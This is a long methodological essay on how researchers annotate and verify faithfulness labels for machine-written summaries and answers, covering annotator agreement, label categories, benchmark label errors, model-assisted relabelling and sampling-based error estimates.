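BertSum's agreement was 95 percent mostly because workers accepted nearly all of its CNN/DailyMail sentences. The pointer-generator model reworded much less than BertSum, yet agreement on its sentences was only 77 percent. The drop from 95 to 70 percent is therefore weak evidence about the effect of rewording alone. More worryingly, agreement on XSum was hardly better than chance.

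Agreement scores that correct for chance are better evidence. In the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Cao and Wang, these scores were lower on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail. Rewording probably makes it harder to judge whether the source supports a summary, although the two datasets also differ in the kinds of errors their summaries contain.

### "Misleading" statements

Some questions divide even experts. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, studied programs that turn structured data, such as weather forecasts or ice hockey results, into prose. Three researchers marked errors in 240 texts by four systems. Their agreement (alpha) depended on the type of error and on what the researchers compared:

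| | Incorrect fact | Not checkable | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which words are wrong | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Number of errors in each text | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Average number of errors for each system | 0.81 | 0.50 | −0.07 |

Averaging helps with incorrect facts because one annotator may find an extra error in one text and another may find one in a different text. Annotators can therefore agree on which system makes more errors without agreeing on each error. However, the 0.81 is uncertain because it is based on only four systems.

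Averaging didn't help with misleading statements, which may give readers a wrong idea without being strictly false. In the guidelines' example, a text says that someone "used to be" a television actor, although the data include only an occupation and a date of birth. The phrase may suggest that the actor has retired or died, but annotators have to guess how other readers will take it.

The annotators were experienced researchers, so carelessness probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Two language models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, differed just as much on the weather texts, marking 7 and 57 misleading passages. It might work better to ask workers what they conclude from the text, for instance whether the actor is still alive, and then compare their answers with the data.

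### A separate label for outside knowledge

Annotation guidelines often don't specify how much outside knowledge a worker may use, which is a common source of disagreement. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to remove it in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. In one of their examples, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan knows that the Masters winner gets a green jacket and sees the summary as supported, while someone else may find no mention of six Masters wins in the article.

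Ding and colleagues label such sentences "out-dependent". Annotators reach a label through a series of questions:

1. Does the sentence state a fact? If not, it is "no-fact".
2. Does the reference text alone imply it? If so, it is "explicitly supported" when the text contains an equivalent for every event, relation and state in the sentence, and "implicitly supported" otherwise.
3. Does the reference text contradict it? If so, it is "contradicting".
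4. Do the reference text and outside knowledge together imply it? If so, it is "out-dependent". If not, it is "fabricated".

If a sentence or its source has several plausible readings that lead to different labels, annotators keep all of them and call the sentence "ambiguous". For example, one article says Turkey insists a jet ignored warnings "to leave its airspace", and the summary takes this to mean Syrian airspace. The article supports or contradicts the summary depending on what "its" refers to.

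Annotators must also supply evidence. For an out-dependent sentence, they cite a reliable web page, which the researchers save with the data. For a fabricated or contradicting sentence, they give evidence from the reference text and explain their reasoning. This keeps annotators from choosing "out-dependent" just because they are unsure.

Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries:

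| Label | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | 63% |
| Implicitly supported | 13% |
| Fabricated | 11% |
| Out-dependent | 8% |
| Contradicting | about 3% |
| Ambiguous | under 1% |

In another version of the paper, the out-dependent share is 9 percent. Ding and colleagues updated some labels after publication and thank a reader for correcting dozens of errors.

They publish no agreement score, so it is unknown whether the new label reduces disagreement. Their quality check may also have enlarged the out-dependent category. They used five language models to look for mistakes in the labels but excluded sentences already marked out-dependent or ambiguous, so the check could add sentences to the out-dependent category but not remove them.

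The definition also conflicts with Cattan and colleagues' rule. In their example about Max's injury, workers should accept that the water was hotter than 80 degrees but reject the general statement that water boils at 100 degrees. Under Ding and colleagues' definition, both statements are out-dependent, so the new label combines statements that the older rule separates.

Annotators have to decide what counts as outside knowledge. Ding and colleagues exclude knowledge of the language itself. But a football fan may see "Red Devils" as just another name for Manchester United, while other readers have to look it up.

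### Yes/no, an extra category or the spread of answers

Researchers have three main ways to handle debatable units. They can make workers answer yes or no, add a category for doubtful cases, or record the share of workers who gave each answer.

Yes/no labels are simple to use, and instructions can settle many debatable cases, but the instructions also affect the error rate. If workers accept only what the reference text states outright, the golf summary contains an error. Under a more lenient rule, it is correct. Converting detailed ratings to yes/no labels also affects the error rate. *Averaging Bias* describes a benchmark that calls a summary faithful only if most annotators give it the top score. A summary rated 1, 0.9 and 0.9 would be labeled unfaithful, despite an average of 0.93.

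Reviewing disputed labels doesn't necessarily settle them. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found that error rates changed after adjudication, and that seeing a language model's reasons influenced the adjudicators. A persuasive explanation can help adjudicators notice a passage they missed, but it can also sway them towards one of two defensible readings.

An extra category for doubtful cases lets readers decide how to count them. In Ding and colleagues' data, 6 percent of GPT-5's sentences were fabricated or contradicting, and another 16 percent were out-dependent or ambiguous. Its error rate is therefore 6 percent, or 22 percent if the doubtful sentences count as errors.

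The choice can change rankings as well. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had experts mark unsupported passages as "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable". A benign passage is one that readers would accept because common sense or world knowledge supports it. Each summary took the worst label of any of its passages:

| | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
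| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |

These 2024 rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic checkers disagreed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of ten models if only unwanted passages count, but ties for seventh if all three kinds count.

Extra categories also give annotators more to disagree about. In the same study, alpha was 0.75 for the clear labels "consistent" and "unwanted", but 0.58 when the researchers grouped benign summaries with consistent ones and added "questionable" as a third class. Both scores reflect labels given after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, agreement was sometimes as low as zero. A definition such as "classification may differ depending on whom you ask" gives annotators little guidance. Ding and colleagues' definitions are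 more exact, and Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) propose recording how a source supports a statement, not just whether it does.

Keeping the share of workers who gave each answer avoids having to define a doubtful category. *FEQA* averages these shares, so a sentence that three of five workers accept enters the average as 60 percent instead of counting as fully supported. But the shares don't distinguish careless mistakes from considered objections, and estimating them reliably takes many workers. If good workers are evenly divided on a statement, three of them will still give the same answer a quarter of the time.

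Suppose a model writes 100 statements, of which 80 are clearly supported, 10 are clearly not supported and 10 are debatable. Workers make no mistakes on the clear ones. The error rate then depends on how many workers would reject each debatable statement:

| Treatment of debatable statements | 40% would reject them | 60% would reject them |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 13.5% | 16.5% |
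| Majority of a very large group | 10% | 20% |
| Average share of "not supported" answers | 14% | 16% |
| Separate category | 10%, plus 10% debatable | 10%, plus 10% debatable |
| Left out | 11% | 11% |

In a very large group of annotators, the majority decides every debatable statement the same way, so a modest shift in opinion doubles the error rate. The average of the annotators' judgments changes much less. Leaving out debatable statements gives a stable figure, but then fewer sentences are judged from a model that writes many vague ones.

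Averaging the answers is a good choice for comparing models because it needs no cutoff. For testing an automatic checker, it makes sense to score debatable units separately, so that the checker doesn't lose points for choosing one of two defensible answers. Yes/no labels with detailed instructions best suit a program that corrects summaries, because it needs a definite decision about each statement. Whichever method they choose, researchers can publish every worker's answer alongside the final label. This takes almost no extra work and lets others recalculate the error rate under a different rule.

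## Testing whether agreed labels are correct

Workers can make the same mistake, so high agreement doesn't prove that their labels are correct. To check the labels, researchers have to label the same texts again using a different method and work out which labels are right.

### What a kappa of 0.85 concealed

Subbiah and colleagues labelled their 96 summaries of short stories that amateurs had posted on Reddit in three ways. Six OpenAI and Anthropic models, the newest from 2024, had written the summaries. A summary counted as faithful if it neither misrepresented the story nor added details the story didn't support.

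In their earlier comparison of platforms, the researchers had called 45 percent of the summaries faithful, a smaller share than either group of workers did. That figure matches the appendix results for a subset of 33 summaries, so the comparison probably covered only those. In the final labels, 8 of the 33 (24 percent) were faithful, so even the researchers had called too many summaries faithful.

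For the main annotation, three new Upwork workers who had passed a short trial judged every sentence and explained each error they marked. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them marked the same sentence. The workers' kappa was 0.85, high enough that most researchers would have published the labels at that point.

Instead, three of the researchers read the summaries themselves without looking at the workers' labels. Each gave one verdict per summary, and they discussed their disagreements until all three agreed. This took about ten hours. Their verdicts differed from the workers' on 30 of the 96 summaries:

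| | Researchers: faithful | Researchers: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers: faithful | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Workers: unfaithful | 11 | 24 | 35 |
| Total | 53 | 43 | 96 |

The researchers found 19 unfaithful summaries that the workers had passed, and missed 11 that the workers had caught. In one story, a terrier believes that his name is Tomorrow because a girl keeps telling him "I'll see you tomorrow". The summary calls him "a small terrier named Tomorrow", an error that only the researchers noticed. The workers caught a summary that switched pronouns for a male narrator, which the researchers had missed.

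Before their discussion, all three researchers agreed on only 46 percent of the summaries, with a kappa of 0.27. Anyone choosing between the two protocols by kappa would have picked the one that found fewer errors.

### Asking workers about suggested errors

In the third protocol, GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary and explained them. The prompt required it to name at least one, even if the summary was fine. Three new Upwork workers wrote whether they agreed with each suggestion and why, then judged the summary as a whole.

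These workers marked 65 summaries as unfaithful, including 36 that the first group had passed. In one of them, a man turns down the main character and then calls her a "Karen", but in the story the man's husband insults her. Neither the first workers nor the researchers had spotted this error.

Some of the suggestions were wrong but persuasive. One from GPT-4 was that a character called Hope was not a victim of a curse, because the curse was aimed at her father. The workers accepted this, although Hope says in the story that the curse gave her the life she leads. The researchers therefore reviewed the errors from this protocol and discarded those that weren't real.

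They then merged the three sets of labels. A summary counted as unfaithful if the first workers or the researchers had found an error in it, or if a suggested error survived the review. That made 60 of the 96 unfaithful:

| Protocol | Marked unfaithful | Confirmed in the merged labels | Share of the 60 found | Found by no other protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 35 | 58% | 2 |
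| Researchers, whole summaries | 43 | 43 | 72% | 4 |
| Workers with suggested errors | 65 | 50 | 83% | 6 |

The suggestions led to the largest gain but also to 15 false alarms. The other two protocols have no false alarms only because the researchers accepted every error reported under them. The researchers also decided which suggested errors were real, so the merged labels still depend heavily on their judgement.

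Only some kinds of help were useful. In a trial on the 33 summaries, 25 of which turned out to be unfaithful, four Upwork workers without help found 12 of the 25. Another four, who first read a critique written by Claude, found only 9. In one critique, Claude identified a real error but called it minor and concluded that the summary was otherwise consistent, which would reassure most readers. Five workers who read arguments for and against a single suspected error found 16, and those who saw several suggestions found 21. The comparison favors this last protocol, because the merged labels include errors found through it.

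Incomplete labels can also make an automatic checker look better than it is. One method had ChatGPT split each summary into claims and GPT-4 judge them. Subbiah and colleagues scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. The method scored 67 percent against the first workers' labels and the researchers scored 69, so the method seemed about as good as an expert. Against the merged labels, the method scored 65 percent and the researchers 86. The true gap is probably smaller than these 21 points, because the merged labels contain the researchers' own verdicts.

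Subbiah and colleagues recommend using several protocols and several groups of annotators. They advise labelling sentences or claims when false alarms would be a serious problem. If missed errors would be a serious problem, they suggest adding model suggestions, followed by a review. They also warn against using Mechanical Turk for this task.

Stories are harder to check than news. A narrator may mislead on purpose, and a line such as "Her heart was mine" may be literal. Subbiah and colleagues removed the stories that were too ambiguous for them to agree on, but many of the remaining errors still involved small changes in meaning. Workers who check news summaries would probably find more than 58 percent of the unfaithful ones.

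### Labelling the same news summaries twice

Cattan and colleagues made a similar check on news by comparing their workers' labels for 74 summaries with the words that Cao and Wang's annotators had marked in them for *CLIFF*. The table counts a summary as clean if the annotators found nothing unsupported in it:

| | Pairs: clean | Pairs: at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Marked words: clean | 10 | 10 |
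| Marked words: at least one error | 0 | 54 |

Cattan and colleagues reread the ten summaries that only the new workers had faulted. They found that the new workers were right about seven and wrong about one. The other two were debatable, and the workers had disagreed about them too.

In one of the seven, the summary says that the United States suspended talks with Russia "to try to broker a cessation of hostilities" in Syria. According to the article, the talks were meant to sustain an existing cessation. A reader looking for wrong words can easily miss "broker" because it fits the topic. The new workers had to answer a separate question about the purpose of the talks, and they rejected the purpose given in the summary.

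At least 7 of the 20 summaries that the earlier annotators had passed therefore contained an error. With so few summaries, the true share could be from 15 to 59 percent. The rate is still high for annotators who had discussed and resolved their disagreements.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the newer protocol. Each summary had about nine pairs, and one rejected pair was enough to fault it, so this protocol would mark more summaries as faulty even if workers were only guessing more often. The rereading confirmed most of the additional findings, but the people who reread the summaries had designed the protocol. They don't report rereading the ten summaries that both groups passed, which may contain errors that neither noticed.

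### Passing a mostly correct summary

Workers who judge a whole summary at once are supposed to reject it if any part is unsupported. *Averaging Bias*, published in August 2026, tests whether the labels in common benchmarks follow this rule. Suppose an article supports two of a summary's three sentences. If each supported sentence scores 1 and each unsupported one scores 0, the strict rule takes the minimum, 0, and the summary is unfaithful. The mean is 0.67, and someone who goes by the overall impression might well accept the summary.

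The benchmarks give only one label per text, so five small and medium-sized language models judged the individual sentences. The researchers calculated the minimum and the mean of each model's verdicts, and compared both with the published label. If the labels follow the strict rule and the model makes no mistakes, the minimum matches them exactly and has a correlation of 1. The mean has a lower correlation, *r*. If a text has *M* sentences and each is supported with probability *p*,

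r² = M × p^(M−1) ÷ (1 + p + … + p^(M−1))

For three sentences and *p* = 0.9, *r* is 0.95. Even perfectly strict labels would therefore correlate strongly with the mean, and the test depends on a small difference.

Model errors can reverse that difference. If a model wrongly rejects one of three supported sentences, the minimum drops from 1 to 0, but the mean drops only to 0.67. A higher correlation for the mean is evidence against strict labelling only if the model's error rate is below a threshold, which the researchers calculated for each benchmark. They estimated the error rates by labelling the sentences of 25 texts from each benchmark.

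| Benchmark | Models for which the mean fits better | Correlation for the largest model: minimum, mean | "Faithful" texts with a sentence that all five models reject | Rejections that a person confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 0.39, 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 0.19, 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 0.40, 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 0.39, 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

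The results are mixed on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. In a simulation, the gap between the two correlations stayed close to zero even when 40 to 60 percent of the labels followed the mean, so a small gap doesn't prove that labels are strict or that they aren't.

HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, the two benchmarks with uniform results, have other problems. HaluEval's creators assumed the existing CNN/DailyMail summaries were faithful and had ChatGPT write false ones. Nobody judged the summaries, so the result doesn't measure how workers judge. More than half of the texts in AggreFact-Other come from a collection in which experts judged individual claims, and 54 percent of its sampled sentences were unclear or fragments.

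The error rates are also less certain than the paper claims. It states that every confidence interval lies below the threshold, but in its table, the upper limits for the five models on AggreFact-CNN run from 22 to 26 percent, above the threshold of 17.5 percent.

The manual review, which is easier to interpret, confirmed that texts labelled faithful can contain unsupported sentences, although some of these are hardly factual errors. At least three of the five unsupported sentences in DiverSumm were leftover text such as "This report will be updated as events warrant".

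Workers could also produce this pattern by applying the strict rule but missing some errors. If they overlook each wrong sentence 30 percent of the time, they will accept 30 percent of summaries with one wrong sentence, 9 percent of those with two and 3 percent of those with three. Summaries with fewer wrong sentences will therefore pass more often, as they would if workers judged by an average. StorySumm's workers missed errors that were obvious once someone pointed them out, which fits this explanation.

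It helps to have workers judge each sentence and let a program apply the strict rule, but workers can still miss errors within a sentence. The researchers repeated the test on two collections in which people had labelled single sentences, and the mean again fitted better for all five models. They then reviewed 20 sentences that people had accepted although every model rejected some part, and confirmed an error in nine. One sentence said that a resolution passed unanimously, while the source said only that "the ayes have it".

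### Rereading the labels that models dispute

Having people relabel a whole collection is expensive, so several projects use language models to select which labels to recheck. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, four models from 2023 and 2024 relabelled 160 examples from each of four collections. When the models' combined label contradicted the original, two of the researchers judged the example again without seeing either label, and discussed any disagreements.

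| Collection | Labels the models disputed | Labels that were wrong | Share of disputes in which the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (news summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (factual claims) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

About one in six of the sampled MNBM labels was wrong. These labels come from Maynez and colleagues' widely used study of XSum summaries. But the models were wrong about more than half of the disputed MNBM labels, so replacing every disputed label with the models' answer would have left more errors than before.

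The models' confidence helps sort the disputes. When the models were more than 95 percent confident, the original label was wrong over two thirds of the time. The share was similar in the disputes that Seo and colleagues reviewed, at 63 percent excluding ambiguous cases.

These error rates are minimums because nobody rereads the labels that the models accept. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) gives an idea of how much each side misses. Its annotators checked each section of chatbot answers to medical questions for factual errors, rather than comparing the answers with one reference text. They agreed unanimously on 77 percent of the sections that several people had judged, and all but six of those sections were labeled "no error".

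GPT-5 then also searched for errors, and medical experts reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed. The experts found an error in 703. GPT-5 had flagged 530 of these and missed 173, or about a quarter. In 70 percent of the reviewed sections, an average first annotator had missed an error that the expert found. That figure exaggerates how often annotators miss errors, because many sections were reviewed because GPT-5 had flagged an error and the annotators hadn't.

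The experts were not a reliable standard either. Two of them agreed on 81 percent of the sections they both reviewed, but they called almost everything an error, and their alpha was only 0.05. They also read comments describing the suspected errors before deciding, which may have influenced them as GPT-4's suggestions influenced the StorySumm workers.

Reviewers seem to do better when they judge each suggested error separately and can leave it undecided. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes this procedure for DeFacto, a collection of news summaries that Liu and colleagues had annotated in 2022. The first annotators had often left errors out of their explanations, so a model suggested more and people reviewed them. The researchers discarded 181 examples that reviewers couldn't decide on. On 150 examples with two reviewers, kappa was 0.73,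 compared with 0.23 for the StorySumm workers who had used suggestions to judge whole summaries. Dropping the hard cases would have raised kappa, so only part of the difference can come from the procedure.

### Using a model instead of workers

If models find errors that people miss, researchers could let them do all the labelling. Wei and colleagues (2024) made an influential case for this in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their checker, SAFE, splits a text into individual facts, searches Google for evidence on each and decides whether the results support it. Its answers matched the human labels on 72 percent of about 16,000 facts from Min and colleagues' biographies.

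The researchers then re-examined a random sample of 100 disagreements. They judged SAFE right in 76 and the human annotator right in 19. If the sample is typical, SAFE was right and the human label wrong for about 21 percent of all facts, and the reverse was true for about 5 percent. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

Most of that 21 percent may come from a difference in sources rather than human error. Min and colleagues' annotators had used Wikipedia, while Wei and colleagues used Google Search for the re-examination. An annotator who correctly rejected a fact because Wikipedia doesn't mention it would count as wrong if the fact appeared on another website. The result shows that SAFE was better at judging whether the web supports a fact, but the annotators had judged whether Wikipedia supports it.

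A claim's label can depend heavily on the source used to check it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues used VeriScore, a checker that relies on web searches, to label claims in model-written biographies. When they repeated the check with each person's Wikipedia article, the articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported.

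Two of the researchers also labeled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's labels. VeriScore agreed with one of them on 80 percent of the claims and with the other on 75 percent, while the two agreed with each other on 78 percent. By that measure, the program was about as good as another annotator.

However, most of VeriScore's mistakes were rejections of supported claims. Among the claims on which both researchers agreed, it was right about 97 percent of those it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. At these rates, if it accepts 40 claims out of 100, about 39 of those and 21 of the 60 it rejects are supported, so the text scores 40 percent when it should score 60. A single agreement figure does not show this bias. The overall agreement would also be different in a normal set of texts, because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims.

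The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of model. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a person label 900 short answers to quiz-style questions. The person looked for false statements, so a correct answer with extra true details counted as correct. Seven language models then labelled the same answers twice, once when asked whether the reference answer supported everything in the answer and once when asked whether anything in it was false.

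With the prompt about support, GPT-5.4's kappa with the person was between 0.02 and 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. With the prompt about falsehood, it was between 0.62 and 0.78. Two people reached a kappa of 0.81 on a third of the answers. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa hardly changed, at 0.69 to 0.74 with the first prompt and 0.71 to 0.76 with the second, apparently because it didn't treat a missing detail as an error with either prompt.

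GPT-5.4 rejected true details that were missing from the reference answer, as a worker checking a summary should, so its low scores don't show that it judges support badly. Annotation projects risk the opposite error. A model with information about fog near Port Hale that night may accept "in thick fog" even though the news item doesn't mention it. Researchers who want to use model labels therefore have to test them against labels from people who followed the same rule of support.

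Replacing workers with a model, even an accurate one, is risky when the labels will be used to test other models, because a tested model that makes the same mistakes as the labeling model will be marked correct. It is safer to have workers label the texts first and then have a model look for errors they missed. People can review the model's suggestions and a random sample of the labels it accepts.

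### Re-checking a random sample

That random sample lets researchers estimate an error rate. If they reread only the disputed labels, they never learn how many mistakes the workers and the model share.

For a set of question-answer pairs, the check could work like this:

1. Take the pairs on which all the workers agreed and draw a random sample from those labelled "supported" and another from those labelled "not supported".
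2. Have new annotators judge the sampled pairs with a different protocol. For instance, they could first write down the sentence in the article that settles the question, or review errors suggested by a model. They shouldn't see the original labels.
3. Where the old and new labels differ, have a third person decide without knowing which is which. This person can also call the pair debatable.
4. Count the labels that were wrong and calculate the error rate with a confidence interval. Report the debatable pairs separately.

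The protocol has to be different because new workers with the same instructions are likely to make the same mistakes. Hiding the labels matters because people readily accept a confident suggestion, as the StorySumm false alarms show.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* uses the Clopper-Pearson method for its intervals. The method finds the lowest and highest true error rates that are still reasonably compatible with the number of mistakes found:

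| Wrong labels found | Estimated error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0 to 3.6% |
| 5 of 100 | 5% | 1.6 to 11.3% |
| 10 of 200 | 5% | 2.4 to 9.0% |
| 25 of 500 | 5% | 3.3 to 7.3% |

Even if a sample of 100 labels contains no mistakes, the error rate in the whole collection could still be over 3 percent. In the paper's MNBM sample, 16.9 percent of the labels were wrong, and the lower limit for the error rate in the whole collection was 11.6 percent.

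The two samples have to be weighted by the size of the groups they represent. Suppose workers agreed on 3,000 pairs, 2,400 of them labelled "supported" and 600 "not supported". A check of 200 pairs from each group finds these mistakes:

| Original label | Pairs | Wrong in the sample | Estimated number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 2,400 | 8 of 200 (4%) | 96 |
| Not supported | 600 | 30 of 200 (15%) | 90 |
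| Total | 3,000 | – | 186 |

About 6.2 percent of the labels are wrong, give or take roughly 2.4 percentage points. Yet the share of unsupported pairs barely changes, from 20 percent to 20.2 percent, because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. The labels would be good enough for estimating how often a model makes errors, but much less suitable for testing a very accurate checker, which would lose up to 6 points for disagreeing with wrong labels.

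The intervals assume that the sampled pairs are independent, so ideally each comes from a different article. At four minutes per article, 200 pairs then take more than 13 hours. Judging eight pairs from each of 25 summaries takes about two and a half hours, but an annotator who misreads an article may get several of its pairs wrong. *Averaging Bias* allowed for this by resampling whole summaries instead of single sentences to calculate its intervals, which usually makes them wider.

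The new annotators will miss errors too. If both groups searched the same texts, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many errors neither found. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If one group finds *a* faulty texts, the other finds *b*, and *c* texts are in both sets, the estimated total is

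a × b ÷ c

In StorySumm, the first workers found 35 unfaithful summaries and the researchers found 43, with 24 in common. The formula estimates the total at 35 × 43 ÷ 24, or about 63. The two groups had found 54 between them, so about nine more should have remained. The workers with suggested errors found six more. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, but both groups tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so 63 is better read as a minimum.
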